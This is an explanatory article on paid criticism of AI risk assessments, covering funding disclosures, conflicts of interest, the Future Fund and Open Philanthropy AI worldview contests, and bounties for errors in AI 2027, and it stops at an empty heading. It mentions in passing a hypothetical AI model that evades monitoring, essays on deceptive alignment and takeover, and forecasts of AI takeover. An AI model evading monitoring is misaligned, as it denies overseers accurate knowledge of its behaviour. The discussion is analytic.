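# Paid criticism and commissioned counter-research on AI risk assessments

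## What paid criticism of an AI risk assessment is

A risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a published judgement of what AI systems can do, when they will be able to do more, or how likely they are to cause serious harm. Forecasting groups, academics, evaluators and AI companies publish these assessments, and governments and AI companies use them to decide what to build and what to restrict. A paid critic is a person or group paid to challenge an assessment, whether or not the payment depends on their conclusions. The sponsor is whoever provides the money. Some paid critics write rebuttals without doing new research. Others do counter-research, which is research intended to test or rebut an existing assessment and does not include advertising or lobbying against it.

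The sponsor may be a party that would gain if the public disbelieved the assessment, or the assessment's author, who wants to learn of mistakes early.

### Three kinds of assessment

Forecasts estimate when AI will gain a particular ability. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for the AI 2027 scenario, published one on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep a team of the best humans in the world without any AI.

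Estimates of catastrophe describe how likely an outcome is, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Some are numbers, but many are only phrases. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer TheZvi called it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would in effect lose control over the future during 2027. He also reported that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. The words "unlikely" and "potential" are too vague to score later.

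The last kind is a report on particular models, by the company that built them or by an outside evaluator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published such a report in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, then examined one section in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

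Donors pay for much of the forecasting. The AI Futures Project asks for donations on its website. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, lists in *Funders* about $47.8 million in grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Epoch AI has also worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Companies pay for their own risk reports. METR relies on donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe often have no dedicated funding, because researchers and writers give them in talks, posts and interviews while being paid for other work.

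### Why outcomes seldom settle the matter

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but someone who forecasts superhuman AI may be able to do so only once in a career, after the decisions that depended on the forecast have been made. Probabilities of catastrophe are even harder to check. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster next year at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no disaster occurs. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A disaster would favour the first person by ten to one, but it would leave few people able to use that evidence.

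Forecasts also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project's date applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the project also calls urgently for a pause. If it persuades people to pause, the forecast will not be tested.

Forecasters also revise their forecasts, as they should, which leaves a reader unsure which version to score. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months of new evidence. Such dates can also be sensitive to the parameters of the models behind them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model. One determines whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially,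 and according to the note, that parameter alone could move the date for replacing programmers from 2028 to 2049.

Some intermediate predictions can be checked. In August 2026 even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By November the group had concluded that it was, and Lifland and colleagues reported the miss themselves. But the evidence for the miss was another estimate, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That assessment drew on Anthropic's private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make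 METR's work harder to check.

Other company data support a slower forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released any of comparable detail. A different set of private records supported a faster forecast the same month, and no outsider could compare the two sets.

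Criticism therefore has to provide much of the testing that outcomes provide in other fields. A critic can check whether the data support the claim, whether the arithmetic holds and whether the conclusion follows. None of these checks requires waiting to see whether a disaster happens. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that a survey of how people used the model gave little information about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, since people often reach true conclusions by poor arguments.

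### Four questions about the money

Payments for criticism go by many names, and the name reveals little about the terms. Four questions bring the terms out.

Paid criticism of an AI risk assessment differs by who pays and what the payer would gain if people stopped believing the assessment. The AI Futures Project offers $100 for an error in its own AI 2027 scenario, according to its *About Us* page. If a chip maker paid for a rebuttal of the same scenario, it would be buying a quite different kind of criticism, even if both critics found the same error.

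Payment terms differ in what they reward. A flat fee rewards effort, while a fee due only if the critic finds the assessment wrong rewards that conclusion. Payment can also depend on the criticism's effect on the sponsor. The AI Futures Project also promises at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, which makes the sponsor the judge of whether the criticism succeeded. The written terms may not cover all of a critic's incentives, since a critic on a flat fee may still hope for a second contract.

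A sponsor that can veto publication can pay for ten honest reviews and release only the most favorable. Publication rights vary even within one company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

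Finally, disclosure means telling readers who paid, how much, and on what terms, but many disclosures say only who paid. Even a fairly open list leaves out smaller amounts. Epoch AI names donors who gave $70,000 or more and says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

| Form | Who usually pays | What the payment depends on | Who controls publication | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
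| Prize contest: the sponsor rewards the best arguments after reading them | The assessment's author or backer | Effect on the sponsor or its judges | Usually the entrant | The public, as a rule: the sponsor announces terms and winners |
| Error bounty: a fee, announced in advance, for each mistake found | The assessment's author | Effect: the sponsor must accept that the mistake is one | The finder | The public knows the terms, though not always the payouts |
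| Commissioned review: a critique by a named reviewer, engaged before the conclusion is known | The assessment's author or backer | Effort | Depends on the contract, from sponsor's veto to reviewer's free hand | Readers of the review, if it appears |
| Adversarial collaboration: people who disagree agree on methods and look for the source of the disagreement | Often a funder outside the dispute | Effort | Both sides jointly | Readers of the joint report |
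| Grant funding | Foundations, governments, individual donors | Planned work; renewal may depend on the funder's opinion of the results | Usually the grantee | Readers of grant lists, above some threshold |
| Industry-commissioned work | A company or trade body with a stake in the answer | Effort on paper; the next contract may depend on the conclusion | Often the sponsor | Varies, and sometimes nobody outside the contract |

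These terms are typical, but a contract can depart from any of them. Some arrangements don't fit any row. METR takes no company money, but it cannot do its work without company access, which can influence it much as a fee can. METR wrote in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships with AI companies had affected the design of the exercise, including an option for any company to withdraw silently. It added that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

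### Conflict of interest, bias and error

That footnote describes a conflict of interest, a circumstance that could bias a judgement, whether or not it has done so. Bias is a tendency in the judgement itself to favour one side, and an error is an inaccuracy in a particular claim.

The last two can be defined arithmetically. If θ is the true value and X is a published estimate, the estimate's error is X − θ. A person's bias is the average of X − θ over many of their estimates of the same kind. An unbiased forecaster will still make some errors, such as a forecast that turns out three years too early. To find a bias, a researcher needs either a run of cases with known answers or a comparison between sponsored and independent work on the same question. Such comparisons are the usual evidence for the funding effect, the tendency of research to favour its sponsor's interest more often than comparable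 independent research does.

People who publish warnings have conflicts of interest, as do people who publish reassurance. When AI 2027 came out, Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentioned that Macroscopic had made an early investment in Anthropic. This documents a conflict of interest but doesn't show bias, and even the likely direction of any bias is unclear. A forecast of very capable AI might raise the value of a stake in Anthropic, while the pause that the group now wants would presumably lower it. Vollmer gave feedback on the scenario and helped run the exercises behind it, but four colleagues wrote the content.

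An organisation can also admit a conflict of interest without admitting bias. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it had free access to models and was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but still has free access to models.

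A body of research can be biased even when none of its authors is. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds those scientists in a varied pool whose sincere views already suit it, then doesn't interfere with their work. Every resulting paper may be honest and free of error, so asking whether a given critic has sold out would not reveal the bias.

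### "He was paid to say it"

Pointing to a critic's fee cannot show that a premise of the critic's argument is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the fee is not one of the premises. Refuting the argument requires finding a fault in it, and once someone has found one, the fee adds nothing to the refutation.

Often, though, readers have only the critic's word for a premise, so the critic's reliability is part of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks an assessment is 50% likely to be wrong. An independent tester would report "wrong" 80% of the time if the assessment were wrong and 20% of the time if it were right, so that report should raise the reader's estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A second tester, who hopes for another contract from a sponsor hostile to the assessment, would report "wrong" 90% of the time if it were wrong and 60% of the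 time if it were right. The same report from this tester should raise the estimate only to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the second tester instead reports that the assessment is right, the odds are 4 to 1 in the assessment's favour, the same as if the independent tester had reported it. However, readers will see that report only if the sponsor allows it.

The other reason to care who pays for research is that unfavorable results may go unpublished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform acted against it. They knew of no published Facebook research on actions that had failed. A reader could confirm every figure in the paper and still not know how many earlier attempts had failed.

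Suppose a forecaster publishes a table showing that AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours. The forecaster says this length doubles every 4 months, and so predicts that AI will do tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, in 28 months. A data-centre builder that fears regulation pays a critic to attack the forecast. The critic points out that in the forecaster's own table the length rose from 2 hours to 16 over 21 months. That is three doublings at 7 months each, and at that rate the seven doublings still needed will take 49 months. Anyone can check this arithmetic, so the forecaster has to correct the figure, however much the critic was paid. The fee does matter when judging what the critic may have left out. Perhaps the latest doubling took only 3 months, which would suggest that the pace is picking up. A sensible reader would accept the correction but check the rest of the table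 before concluding that the forecast is too early.

Now suppose the interests are reversed and the data is private. An AI company reports that its model almost never evades monitoring. A group campaigning for a pause hires a consultant, who reports from logs he will not release that the model evades monitoring significantly more often than the company said. Chance alone would produce such a result one time in twenty. The finding deserves attention if the consultant ran only one test. But if he ran twenty independent tests and reported the most striking result, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance alone was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers cannot tell which happened, so they have good reason to ask whether the fee depended on the result and who chose what to publish. The consultant could remove much of the doubt by registering the test plan before starting or by letting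 a third party inspect the logs. A consultant hired by the company to defend its report would owe readers the same safeguards.

METR's work inside Anthropic resembles this second case, with better disclosure and no cash from the company. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledges readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are taking on trust. The usual extra check, whether a finding goes against the host's interest, helps little here. Faster progress is awkward for a company that has called for a slowdown, but it may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when the report came out.

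## Prize contests for arguments against the sponsor's own view

Between June 2022 and May 2023, three contests offered money for arguments that the sponsor, or the movement around it, was wrong. All three came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Two were only about AI. The other accepted criticism of anything the movement believed or did, and gave one of its largest awards to a review of an AI forecast. The sponsors had different ways of setting prize amounts for changing minds, but in every contest they or people close to them judged whether an entry had done so.

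### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. Essay prizes are common in philosophy, but Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) pointed out that the size of these prizes was new, as was the requirement that entrants change the judges' credences, or degrees of belief.

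Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize for the Fund, gave two reasons for it. The Fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that he thought outsiders had not examined enough, and better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He also wanted a decisive test of prizes as a form of philanthropy. Beckstead hoped that prizes this large would show whether some people were right that speculation about advanced AI was foolish and that experts could easily explain its errors if they bothered to engage.

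He then published his own probabilities as odds at which he was willing to bet on either side. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the economy as much as such AI would. He gave a 20% chance that someone would develop AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential by losing control of AGI.

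The Fund promised $500,000 for a published analysis that moved the catastrophe figure to 7% or 35%, the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, or the 2100 figure to 30%. Moving the catastrophe figure or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The Fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard critique of its position. A new standard reference on any of the questions would earn the same amount, even if its author agreed with the Fund. If nobody reached a threshold, the Fund would still pay $50,000 to each of the three most useful entries and $15,000 to at least three more.

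Beckstead conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. He therefore arranged for the company Good Judgment Inc. to select a backup jury of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting short-term events. The jury would review some of the popular or nominated entries and could recommend awards that the Fund had refused. For the largest prizes, the Fund would then pay $200,000 or more to at most one entrant per question. An author who convinced the jury but not the Fund could count on only 40% of a $500,000 prize, or 13% of a $1.5 million one.

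The jury did little to help authors who had gone unnoticed. The Fund did not plan to read every entry. It would rely partly on researchers it trusted to pick out the serious ones, and it would not explain individual decisions.

No one found out how well the contest worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the 23 December deadline, and the Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that the Fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

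### What the thresholds rewarded

The prize was the same for moving Beckstead from 15% down to 7% as for moving him up to 35%, though the upward move required stronger evidence. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). Evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives the strength of the evidence in bits, so one bit doubles or halves the odds. Moving from 15% (odds of 0.176) to 7% (0.075) divides the odds by 2.34, which takes about 1.2 bits. Moving from 15% to 35% (0.538) multiplies them by 3.05, which takes about 1.6 bits.

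| Belief | Movement | Bits needed | Prize | Prize per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% to 7% | 1.2 | $500,000 | $410,000 |
| | 15% to 35% | 1.6 | $500,000 | $310,000 |
| | 15% to 3% | 2.5 | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| | 15% to 75% | 4.1 | $1.5 million | $370,000 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 10% | 1.2 | $500,000 | $430,000 |
| | 20% to 45% | 1.7 | $500,000 | $290,000 |
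| | 20% to 3% | 3.0 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| | 20% to 75% | 3.6 | $1.5 million | $420,000 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% to 30% | 1.8 | $500,000 | $280,000 |

Wherever the Fund offered a prize in both directions, it paid more per bit of evidence for reassurance than for alarm. The chances of winning also favored reassurance. If someone's beliefs are coherent, the probability they hold now must equal the average of those they may hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Beckstead had kept reading until he reached either 7% or 35%. If u is the chance of reaching 35% first, then 35u + 7(1 − u) = 15, and u is 2/7, or 29%. By his own estimate, then, a reassuring essay was two and a half times as likely to win as an alarming one. The thresholds for AGI by 2043 give the same ratio. An upper threshold of 29% for catastrophe would have required as much evidence as the lower one. There is no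 indication that the Fund intended this tilt, and many readers of the forums where it advertised thought the danger was greater than 15%, but an entrant who cared only about money should have argued that AI was safer or further off.

Thresholds also reward partial progress poorly. Suppose two entries each supply half the evidence needed to move Beckstead from 15% to 7%, or about 0.6 bits each. The first moves him to 10.3%, and the second, which he reads later, moves him to 7%. Under a strict reading of the schedule, the Fund would pay only the second author, or neither if an entry had to produce the whole shift alone. The Fund said it might give partial credit to entries that together triggered a prize, but this was at its discretion, so neither author could count on $250,000.

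Suppose the entries disagree, and Beckstead first reads an alarming one that supplies half the evidence needed to reach 35%. It moves him from 15% to 23.6%. A reassuring entry strong enough to have taken him from 15% to 7% then takes him only to 11.6% and misses the threshold. If he had read the reassuring entry first, he would still have ended at 11.6%, but its author would have had a claim to $500,000.

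One commenter proposed replacing threshold prizes with a fixed payment per bit of movement in the sponsor's estimate. Most people would rather have a tenth of a large prize for certain than a 10% chance of all of it, so this should attract more entrants. The commenter also noted that threshold prizes reward omitting evidence. An author who knows of two bits of evidence for reassurance and one bit for alarm would move Beckstead's estimate to 8.1% by presenting everything, and win nothing. Omitting the alarming evidence would move it to 4.2% and earn $500,000. Paying per bit removes this incentive only if the sponsor pays for each piece of evidence separately, because an author paid for net movement still earns less by including opposing evidence.

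The reply was that small updates are worth disproportionately little, so that going 10% of the way to a threshold has only about 1% of the value of reaching it. The example was a funder who divides a budget between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI, thinks the two equally likely, and gets logarithmically diminishing returns from each. The best split then matches the probabilities. If the funder's probability of early AI rises to 51%, it moves 1% of the budget, and that money does only slightly more good. If the probability rises to 60%, the funder moves ten times as much money and gains roughly ten times as much on each dollar. The gain from changing a probability from q to p is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is 0.0002 for the move to 51% and 0.0201 for the move to 60%, about 100 times as much.

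Under the formula, when Beckstead starts at 15% and reads the first half-way entry, that entry is worth 31% of the full move to 7%. That would justify about $155,000, more than the threshold guaranteed and less than the $250,000 due under payment per bit. But a further comment in the same exchange pointed out that the valuation depends on who makes it. Someone who already believes the final figure will value the early steps most. Judged from 7%, the first entry delivered 78% of the benefit, because it corrected the worst of the misallocation. A sponsor that pays on the day it changes its mind will therefore tend to underpay whoever started the change. Another commenter suggested basing the total pool on the total update and dividing the credit afterwards, so that at least who is paid wouldn't depend on the reading order.

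Beckstead defended large thresholds on the practical grounds that big changes in probability have clearer consequences and are easier to recognise. This seems right. At $410,000 per bit, persuading him to move from 15% to 14% would have been worth about $47,000, and few people can tell whether they think something is 14% or 15% likely.

He also asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. The replies under the Future Fund announcement had little to do with the size of the prizes. Habryka had started to write a case that the risk was higher, but did not know which uncertainties lay behind Beckstead's figure. nostalgebraist asked why critical expert reviews of earlier reports had not already changed the Fund's view. Linch thought three months was enough only for people who had already thought of or written a counterargument. The prize was meant to test outsiders' silence, but Miles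 Brundage warned that the in-group prose and citations would put them off.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

The collapse of FTX left people who had begun work on entries without a contest to enter. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), published on 21 November, promised them a replacement and extended eligibility to anything published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the terms the following March. Entrants had until the end of May to address one of two questions similar to Beckstead's: the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI came by 2070.

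Open Philanthropy's contest offered much less money than the Future Fund's, $225,000 in all, but entrants also took less risk. It would award two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000 to the six best essays. Entries were ranked against one another with no threshold, so Open Philanthropy would pay the full amount even if the best essay did not shift anyone's views. One therefore cannot infer from a $50,000 prize how far the judges' views shifted, whereas one could have inferred a good deal from a $500,000 award from the Future Fund.

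Judges gave each essay one mark out of ten for how much it changed their beliefs (67% of the score) and another for how well it clarified the underlying concepts (33%). The panel was anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's opinions. Its members disagreed widely, with probabilities of catastrophe ranging from about 5% to about 50%. That gap of 4.2 bits is slightly larger than the shift the Future Fund had required for its $1.5 million prize for arguments that the risk was higher than it believed. A persuasive essay arguing for 20% would therefore have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others'.

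Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) also allowed the sponsor to disqualify any entry that disparaged it or injured its reputation. This clause, in a list of prohibited content, looks like standard legal wording, and there is no indication that Open Philanthropy used it, but it is odd in a contest for criticism. An entrant who wanted to argue that the sponsor's AI grants had done harm would have had to trust the sponsor not to apply it.

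Some authors also sold investors a share of their possible winnings through Manifund's *AI Worldviews* page. This gave the authors some money early and gave the investors a financial interest in whether the essays pleased the judges.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries, so the prize money came to about $1,670 per entry. It announced the winners in September 2023.

| Prize | Author and essay | Claim |
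|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, *AGI and the EMH* | Interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | The sudden rise of human abilities is no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of its alignment |
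| $37,500 | David Wheaton, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Comparable classes of past events can supply a starting probability for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | AI trained to imitate people probably does not threaten human survival |
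| $25,000 | Alex Bates, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Estimates of AI risk change substantially once the forecaster allows for uncertainty in each input |

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) warned readers not to infer too much from the list of winners. The judges did not endorse every argument, and often found some of an essay's claims much more convincing than others. They sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Schukraft said the best recent challenge came from outside the contest, in a forecasting tournament whose organisers received a separate $75,000.

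A reader said the winning entries seemed to point towards less worry and asked how much Open Philanthropy's view had changed. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that he would not say the entries had collectively changed even the judges' opinions "a ton". He added that a search for the best challenges to a worried outlook would naturally find essays expressing less worry than the judges felt.

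The caveats and the reply are candid but give readers little to use. One commenter, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates and still stood by it, could not tell whether the judges had found an answer to the rebuttal or had just admired the essay's clarity. Without that information, the commenter expected most of the authors' and judges' effort to be wasted. Another was upset because the awards seemed to show that Open Philanthropy was becoming less concerned about AI, and asked it to state its views at the top of the announcement. A few sentences from each judge on which arguments had changed which of their probability estimates, and by how much, would have answered both complaints.

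### A contest open to any criticism

The third contest was the earliest and broadest. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (June 2022) invited criticism of any idea, organisation or practice in effective altruism. They justified paying for criticism by arguing that good criticism is scarcer than it should be, because checking someone else's facts brings little recognition and charities lack the signal that a company gets when it loses money. The judges would consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. Becoming more confident counted, so an author who checked a piece of work and found it sound could also win. This avoided the Future Fund's problem of offering its largest prizes only for disagreement.

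The contest drew 341 entries, and the organisers awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. They had offered another $100,000 for work likely to cause a "very significant course adjustment" in the movement, but did not award it. Alex Bates, who later won a prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, received the largest sum, $25,000, for two pieces on how the charity evaluator GiveWell models cost-effectiveness.

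Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation in brains and in evolution. The evolutionary comparison serves as a kind of upper bound, because a search using as much computation as evolution did should be enough to produce intelligence. Lin objected that matching evolution's computation does not guarantee success, because nobody knows how to specify a set of possible programs that both contains a general intelligence and allows an efficient search. She also gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of the time would scale up to AGI.

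The judges thought that these points addressed the core of the report. They complained, however, that Lin had shown why readers need not accept its arguments without saying what decision-makers should believe instead. A commenter noted that her technical section covered only feedforward networks, a simple design in which information passes through once, with no memory. Lin agreed that she had not shown that other designs could not scale. She had meant to rebut one argument for optimism about scaling and to illustrate how someone might prove such limits.

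Another entry won nothing and became better known as a result. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* argued that the movement depended on a few very rich donors, especially Bankman-Fried, and so had an incentive to adopt opinions that suited them. It cited the favourable coverage he had received from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. The author, who wrote under the name Sven Rone, submitted it before the September deadline, about two months before FTX collapsed. One panelist disagreed with some of its claims but listed it among the entries worth reading that had just missed out. The prize money was Bankman-Fried's, provided through a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund.

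That is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that the money influenced the decision. The essay did not predict fraud, 309 other entries also won nothing, and it stands out among them largely because of what happened afterwards. Still, its argument that people who depend on a donor should examine the donor more carefully did not require any knowledge of fraud.

### The sponsor as judge

When Open Philanthropy announced its contest, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader judging panel. He wrote that a foundation offering a prize to advance knowledge would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other seats with leading researchers. He added that effective altruists had strong and unusual opinions about AI, and that deliberation in a like-minded group tends to entrench its existing beliefs. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and said that Open Philanthropy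 had considered outside judges. It decided against them because the purpose was to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. A commenter called Larks also defended the decision, arguing that if a social conservative joined the panel, an author might win with arguments that appealed to that judge but were of no use to Open Philanthropy.

Thorstad answered by distinguishing arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. A sponsor that wants to improve its own decisions has to be convinced before it will act, so its own judgement is the natural test. But if its assumptions are the problem, that test screens out the arguments it most needs. David Mathers suggested that the sponsor commit in advance to act on the verdict of a diverse panel, whether or not the panel's reasons convinced it. None of the three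 sponsors made that commitment. The Future Fund's superforecasters could make it pay an author but not change its grants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, entered the 2022 contest with an attack on the contest itself. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he praised the organisers for asking whether an entry had changed a judge's mind, but objected to their list of other virtues, such as being constructive, focused and aware of existing replies. He thought these were mostly sensible as advice to authors, but as judging criteria they would penalise a critic who had found a serious fault and had no remedy to offer. He also listed 21 assumptions that he thought the contest treated as settled, including utilitarianism and the importance of quantification. He argued that a panel of insiders would do little harm if it paid strictly for changed minds, because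 insiders know best whether their own minds have changed. If the panel rewarded other qualities, insiders would be deciding what respectable criticism looks like, which he considered a serious problem.

The writer Michael Nielsen called a related habit "EA judo". People in effective altruism respond to a sound criticism by saying it will help them do more good, which turns every successful attack into an argument for the movement. He thought it would be amusing to appoint a second panel of strong opponents of the movement, and that they might well reach different conclusions.

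Fin Moorhouse, one of the organisers, had already explained the choice of judges in the comments under Vaintrob and colleagues' announcement. He said insiders had the background to recognise underrated critiques, and their involvement would show that the movement's main organisations took the contest seriously. He also asked readers which outsiders they would have preferred. Another judge, the blogger Applied Divinity Studies, added that a submission that made no sense to effective altruists was unlikely to improve effective altruism.

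The results count against the simplest version of the objection. Nielsen won $5,000 and Mowshowitz $1,000, and several judges began to use the phrase "EA judo" themselves. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a fundamental criticism, rejecting the usual framework for thinking about the value of future people. But Nielsen and Mowshowitz, who questioned how the movement handles criticism, together received 5% of the prize money. One panelist guessed that entries that challenged foundations more were less likely to make crisp recommendations, since doing either well takes a lot of work. If so, giving credit for practical suggestions shifts money away from fundamental criticism, even when every judge is fair.

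The choice of judges also cannot correct for which critics enter. One panelist, a self-described leftist and non-consequentialist, noticed that the most vocal online critics had not entered. The panelist found this unsurprising because people who want a movement to disappear have no reason to help it improve.

Gavin Leech, a judge who had read 170 of the entries, offered a different explanation for the shortage of fundamental critiques among the winners. He argued that a deep challenge does not change readers' minds at the time. It makes them slightly more likely to notice a problem the next time they meet it, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten why. His favourite example was a 2012 debate between 80,000 Hours and some Marxists, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have expected. He had already raised the debate in a comment under the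 contest's announcement, where he said that the socialist side had the weaker case, but that its points about systemic change and about looking only where measurement is easy described the two biggest ways the movement later changed. A reader replied that, if so, the movement had never properly acknowledged its debt to the critics.

This account is plausible but almost impossible to test, because the influence it describes leaves no trace. If it is true, prize contests of this kind will underpay any criticism that takes three years to work, because judges pay for the changes of mind they notice before they have to decide, and in 2022 they had about a month.

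### What the contests changed

While the 2022 contest was still being judged, two commenters asked for a follow-up on whether it had led to anything. One suggested that the largest organisations report what they had changed and that winning authors say whether anyone had addressed their concerns. Neither the contest's organisers nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published such a follow-up. Mowshowitz later reviewed his own entry and called it "largely a failed experiment" that had probably not changed minds, although a reader told him that the fall of FTX had made it look prophetic.

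The clearest recorded effect came from an entry on deworming pills, which won one of the $1,000 awards. It argued that GiveWell had not properly accounted for how the benefits of deworming fade over time. Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that including more of this decay would lower the programme's estimated value. He said that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants, and that the criticism would probably affect future recommendations. The judges doubted that the entrants' own correction was accurate, but GiveWell could work out how a revision would have changed its spending because its published model included a specific quantity to revise. No sponsor has published a comparable figure for any of the essays about AI.

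## Bounties for errors in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 came with a numerical model that critics could check, and its authors offered a set payment for each kind of correction. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over its own development and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. One of the research supplements, the timelines forecast, uses simulations to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, which is roughly an AI that does a human AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

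The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error in AI 2027, $250 or more for convincing the project that it should have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing scenarios that would have qualified for the $2,500, and invited anyone who disagreed with a forecast to bet against it.

At least one person soon wrote an alternative. In Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI takeoff until the next decade. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* welcomed and answered it without mentioning a prize. The best-documented bounty is $500 to titotal, a pseudonymous physicist.

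### Bets with sceptics

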